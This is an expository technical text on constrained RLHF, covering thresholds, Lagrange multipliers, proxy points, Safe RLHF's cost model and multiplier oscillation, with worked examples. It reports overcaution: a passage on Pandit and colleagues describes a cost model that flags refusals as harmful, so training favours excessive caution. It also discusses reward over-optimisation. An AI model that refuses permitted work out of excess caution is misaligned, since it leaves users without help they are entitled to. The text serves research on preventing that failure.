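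*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) distinguishes an absolute threshold, E_π[r_k] ≥ b, from a relative one, E_π[r_k] − E_ref[r_k] ≥ Δ. An unknown offset for each prompt changes what the absolute threshold requires, but it cancels from the relative one, provided both averages cover the same mix of prompts. In the earlier example, harmlessness scores averaged 2 on a tax question and −41 on a question about medicines. An even mixture of the two would give a reference average of −19.5. If 60% of the training prompts were about tax, the untrained policy would average −15.2 and appear to exceed the reference by 4.3 points.

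### What a threshold costs

For Gaussian rewards, Mroueh's upper bound on the standardised gain is √(2·KL). Raising an objective by δ standard deviations over the reference policy therefore requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/2 nats, which is 0.5 nats for one standard deviation, 2 for two and 4.5 for three. For uncorrelated objectives, these minimums add. If two objectives with correlation ρ must both rise by one standard deviation, the minimum is 1/(1 + ρ) nats, which is 0.67 at a correlation of 0.5, 2 at −0.5 and 5 at −0.8.

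We can also calculate the multiplier. If r₀ has a spread of σ₀ and the constrained reward has a spread of σ_k, the earlier formula for the standardised gain gives

λ_k = max(0, (βδ − ρσ₀) / σ_k).

The table applies this to helpfulness and harmlessness rewards with spreads of 1 and 5, at β = 0.5. Harmlessness has to rise by at least one standard deviation, except in the last row.

| Correlation | Multiplier | Helpfulness gain | Harmlessness gain |
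| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.5 | 0 | +2.00 | +1.00 |
| 0 | 0.1 | +2.00 | +1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| −0.5, no constraint | – | +2.00 | −1.00 |

In the first row, training for helpfulness alone raises harmlessness enough to meet the threshold, so the multiplier is zero and the constraint has no effect. In the second, the multiplier must be positive, but helpfulness does not fall because the policy moves further from the anchor. Helpfulness falls only when the rewards conflict.

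Constraints are well suited to an objective that the policy almost always meets. In a weighted sum, a safety check with a 95% pass rate has little influence. With a threshold of 99%, its multiplier grows until the policy reaches that rate, at λ = 1.65β for an independent check. This adds only 0.025 nats of KL divergence from the reference, compared with 0.49 nats for raising a check from 50% to 95%. The multiplier must be fairly large because the reward varies so little when nearly every response passes.

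### Thresholds from a trusted evaluation

Moskovitz and colleagues use thresholds to stop training from raising a reward past its *proxy point*, the level beyond which a higher reward means worse responses. In their experiments, GPT-2 wrote the next line of everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, which measures overlap with the real next line, and the other depended on whether a classifier assigned the generated and real lines the same intent, such as asking a question.

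To find the proxy points, they trained policies on one reward at a time without a KL penalty and regularly measured quality with a separate evaluation. Quality rose and then fell. They fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards and took its peak, at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Because the rewards were correlated, this peak differed from the two proxy points found separately, and using it to set the two thresholds gave better results.

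The reference here is the evaluation rather than a policy, and the method must run that evaluation repeatedly. In practice, that would mean pausing training to ask people for ratings. The experiments instead used an average of six automatic measures of wording and diversity, which the researchers chose so that quality would eventually fall. The results therefore show that proxy points help when over-optimisation occurs and the developer can measure it, but they provide little evidence about human preferences.

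The two best versions made closeness to the pretrained model the objective and turned both rewards into constraints. Because the objective contains no reward, the scale of the rewards can't affect the optimum. One version required each reward to reach at least its proxy point, while the other required each reward to equal it, using multipliers that could become negative and push a reward back down. Both beat PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had picked those weights from ten trial runs, as many as they used to find the proxy points. The equality version did slightly better, perhaps because the other let the intent reward exceed its proxy point.

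With thresholds 10% lower, quality improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. With thresholds 10% higher, training gave no weight to closeness to the pretrained model and raised the rewards past the point where they were useful. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a reward model based on a language model, repeats the search for the proxy point several times and keeps the most conservative result. This guards against over-optimisation but probably gives up some quality.

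Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for thresholds within a single run, which took about twice as long as an ordinary one. The search worked much better when it started near the pretrained model's scores, because random starting points led to combinations that the policy could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Even so, they had to limit each attempt to an eighth of the run, or the policy would often spend most of its training on one unreachable pair of thresholds.

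### A cost model with a meaningful zero

*Safe RLHF* takes its threshold from labels. It maximises a helpfulness reward and limits a *cost*, C(x, y), which is higher for more harmful responses. For each pair, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_w C(x, y_w)) − log σ(s_l C(x, y_l)).

Here y_w is the more harmful response, and s is +1 for a response that labellers marked as harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two terms are equivalent to comparing each response with an imaginary one that has a cost of zero, on the border between safe and unsafe. That border is at zero for every prompt, so the labels remove the arbitrary offsets.

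Ideally, the constraint would keep the cost of every response below zero. Reinforcement learning can't guarantee this, so *Safe RLHF* constrains the average cost instead. The average can be acceptable even when some responses are serious failures. For example, if 90% of responses have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of +18, the average is zero. The developer can allow for this by setting a stricter threshold, and *Safe RLHF* used 0 in its first round of training and −3 in the next two.

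Over the three rounds, the share of Alpaca-7B's responses that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. In the third round, when the model was already safe enough, training mostly improved helpfulness. But each round also used new comparisons, new reward and cost models and a new KL anchor, and the last two rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

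A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged the responses against those of the original model. Weights of 0.5 or less and weights of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the objectives better, but still improved them less than the multiplier did.

In theory, a fixed weight should be able to match the result of *Safe RLHF*'s changing multiplier. With a KL penalty, the constrained problem has a single optimal policy, which is also optimal for a weighted sum that uses the final multiplier as its weight. The fixed weights tested may have done worse because the right weight lay between them, or because changing the weight during training helped the policy reach the optimum. The KL penalty could also have contributed, because *Safe RLHF* divides the combined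 reward by 1 + λ but leaves the KL coefficient unchanged, so the penalty becomes stricter relative to helpfulness as λ grows. The scale of the cost therefore still affects training, because it changes the size of λ.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the cost model's zero is unreliable because comparing two safe responses still pushes up the cost of the slightly worse one. They note that k responses have k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, and give an example with five responses in which a safe one ends up with a positive cost. However, the published loss includes both responses' safety labels for every pair, so each label counts k − 1 times. With that weighting, if the labels are consistent, a safe response always has a negative cost at the optimum.

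Pandit and colleagues' measurements are more worrying than their theory. They had the *Safe RLHF* model answer 1,000 prompts. Its own cost model rated only 94 of the answers as safe, while human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. The cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" even in refusals. The prompts resembled the training data of Pandit and colleagues' own cost model, but the *Safe RLHF* cost model also did badly on XSTest. If a cost model's zero point is this much too strict, the multiplier stays high and training favours excessive caution.

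Pandit and colleagues therefore train their cost model on safety labels alone. *Safe RLHF* had tried using a plain safety classifier as the cost and found that it improved harmlessness much less. The results may differ because Pandit and colleagues selected 2,500 training examples specifically to include harmless uses of alarming words.

### Multipliers that overshoot

A multiplier grows while the policy violates the constraint, so it is at its highest when the policy first reaches the threshold. Training then pushes the policy well past the threshold, and the multiplier falls until the policy violates the constraint again. The balance between objectives in the final model can depend on where in this cycle training stops.

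*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with two responses. One scores 1 for helpfulness and −0.7 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0 and 0.3. Average harmlessness must not be negative, so the policy can give the helpful response at most 30% of the time. The reference policy gives it exactly 30% of the time, and β is 0.05.

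With a multiplier of 1, both responses have a combined reward of 0.3, and the reference policy is optimal. But at 0.9 the optimal policy gives the helpful response 76% of the time, and at 1.1 only 5% of the time. Ordinary updates never stopped oscillating. This sensitivity may also explain the weight sweep result in *Safe RLHF*, since a jump from 1 to 2 could easily miss a narrow range of good weights.

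Standard theory guarantees only that the averages over training converge, which is little help to a developer who releases the last policy. Li and colleagues' *optimistic* method adjusts the multiplier using the trend in the violation. In their language-model experiment, the update replaces the current violation g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. If the violation has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, the update uses −0.2, so the multiplier starts to fall before the policy reaches the threshold. They prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if training solves each step exactly, and to a region around the optimum for real models.

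They tested the method with the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher on both objectives, while ordinary updates ended with worse safety. However, they chose large steps to make ordinary training unstable. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in *Safe RLHF*, so it is unclear how much the method helps at normal settings.

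Practical details can add to the delay. Moskovitz and colleagues found that momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, kept their multipliers high long after the policy had met the constraints. Early in training, inaccurate predictions of future reward also made the multipliers respond to nonexistent violations. *Safe RLHF* estimates the cost from a moving average, which reduces noise but makes the multiplier slower to react.

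Pandit and colleagues avoid the delay by using a fixed penalty. They maximise E[r₀] − λ · max(0, E[C] − d), where d is the limit on the average cost, so the penalty applies as soon as the policy exceeds the limit and stops when it returns. This is equivalent to a Lagrangian whose multiplier can't exceed λ. If λ is larger than the multiplier needed to enforce the constraint, the optimal policy is the same as without this cap. If λ is smaller, the policy violates the constraint permanently, as it would under a weighted sum with weight λ.

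The scale of the main reward matters again because someone has to choose λ. Pandit and colleagues prove that the violation is at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the minimum λ for this guarantee doubles. For rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, the guarantee requires a λ of at least 1,000. In practice, they tried several moderate values. Human judges preferred their model to *Safe RLHF* in 54% of comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, but the two methods differed in their cost models as well as their penalties.

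### Thresholds that no policy can reach

If a threshold cannot be reached, an ordinary multiplier keeps growing. The main reward's share of the combined signal then shrinks towards zero, and the impossible constraint dominates training. A fixed penalty limits this effect because the weight on the constraint stays at λ.

Sometimes no policy can reach both thresholds. Each multiplier then grows, eventually in proportion to its reward's shortfall in raw points. In the exact problem, the policy approaches the point that minimizes the sum of the squared shortfalls, which breaks scale invariance by giving more weight to rewards with larger scales. Moskovitz and colleagues capped each multiplier at 1. With unreachable thresholds, both multipliers would stay at 1 and training would use an unweighted sum of the rewards, which is consistent with what they saw when they raised the thresholds by 10%.

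When the possible responses are few enough to list, a developer can check in advance whether any policy can meet the threshold. Latham and Moharrami use a fixed set of comparisons and solve only for the multiplier, since the exact solution gives the policy for each value. To test a threshold, they use the policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward on the constrained objective. If this policy doesn't clear the threshold by the margin of estimation error, the cautious version of their algorithm stops and reports the problem. They also show that the multiplier is at most a feasible policy's loss on the main objective, including the KL penalty, divided by that policy's margin above the threshold. For a loss of 2 points, a margin of 0.1 limits the multiplier to 20, while a margin of 0.01 allows 200.

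In their experiment, they maximised safety and constrained helpfulness. They set the threshold 70% of the way from the reference policy's average helpfulness to the highest achievable average. Such a threshold can always be met. It scales with the reward, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policies meet it. But it depends on the reference policy, so a more helpful reference would raise the threshold. The final policy's helpfulness came within 0.001 of the threshold on the training data and exceeded it on the test data, while its safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. However, the policy only had to choose between two existing responses per prompt, and the same reward models produced all the scores.

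Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, find the multiplier without training the language model at all. They sample several responses per prompt from the reference policy and minimise

β E_x[log E_ref[exp((r − λC)/β)]] + λτ,

where τ is the highest average cost they allow. The average cost falls steadily as λ rises, so a binary search finds the answer. If the most helpful policy already meets the limit, λ is zero. If no policy meets it, there may be no finite solution, so they search only up to a maximum value. They then use r − λC to pick the best of several responses, which gave the best results of the methods they tried that leave the model unchanged.

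The multiplier can't oscillate because it never changes after this calibration, but it can become outdated if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. The method also relies on the reference policy to produce suitable responses. If every sampled response to a hostile prompt is harmful, no multiplier can lower the estimated cost on that prompt by much.

### Aiming at the reward of a demonstration

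Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, take a target for each prompt from a human-written or otherwise good response. They replace the reward with

−(r(x, y) − r(x, y_demo))².

A response scores highest when its reward equals the demonstration's. Subtracting the demonstration's reward removes the offset, as in the methods that use reference rewards as soft thresholds, but here a response loses points for exceeding the target as well as for falling short. This avoids over-optimisation without a search for proxy points, but it requires a demonstration for every training prompt and limits the policy to the demonstrations' level.

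On each prompt, the average squared distance between the reward and the target equals the squared gap between the policy's mean reward and the target, plus the variance of the reward. The method therefore also discourages variation in the reward, unlike a constraint on the average reward.

When there are several rewards, Rita and colleagues rescale the squared distances to a common spread and add them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for brevity. For the weighted sum in the table, they tuned the weight on length to match the demonstrations.

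| Training | Quality reward | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 |
| Before training | 0.45 | 115 |
| Maximise quality | 5.64 | 95 |
| Match quality only | 4.17 | 138 |
| Tuned weighted sum | 4.68 | 50 |
| Match quality and length | 4.23 | 39 |

Matching both rewards brought the model close to the demonstrations without tuning weights. Matching quality alone left the summaries more than three times as long, so the method controls only what the rewards measure. A language model judged that matching both rewards and using the tuned weighted sum gave results equally close to the demonstrations overall. Each demonstration supplies both targets, so at least one response can reach them together, which separately chosen thresholds don't guarantee.

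The method has no multipliers that could lag or grow without limit, but an objective far from its target can still outweigh the others. Before rescaling, each objective's influence per point is proportional to its distance from its target. If coding scores are 4 points below expert demonstrations and style scores are half a point below, a point of coding has eight times the influence of a point of style. Rescaling reduces this imbalance, but it can magnify the small remaining distances on an objective that already matches its demonstrations.
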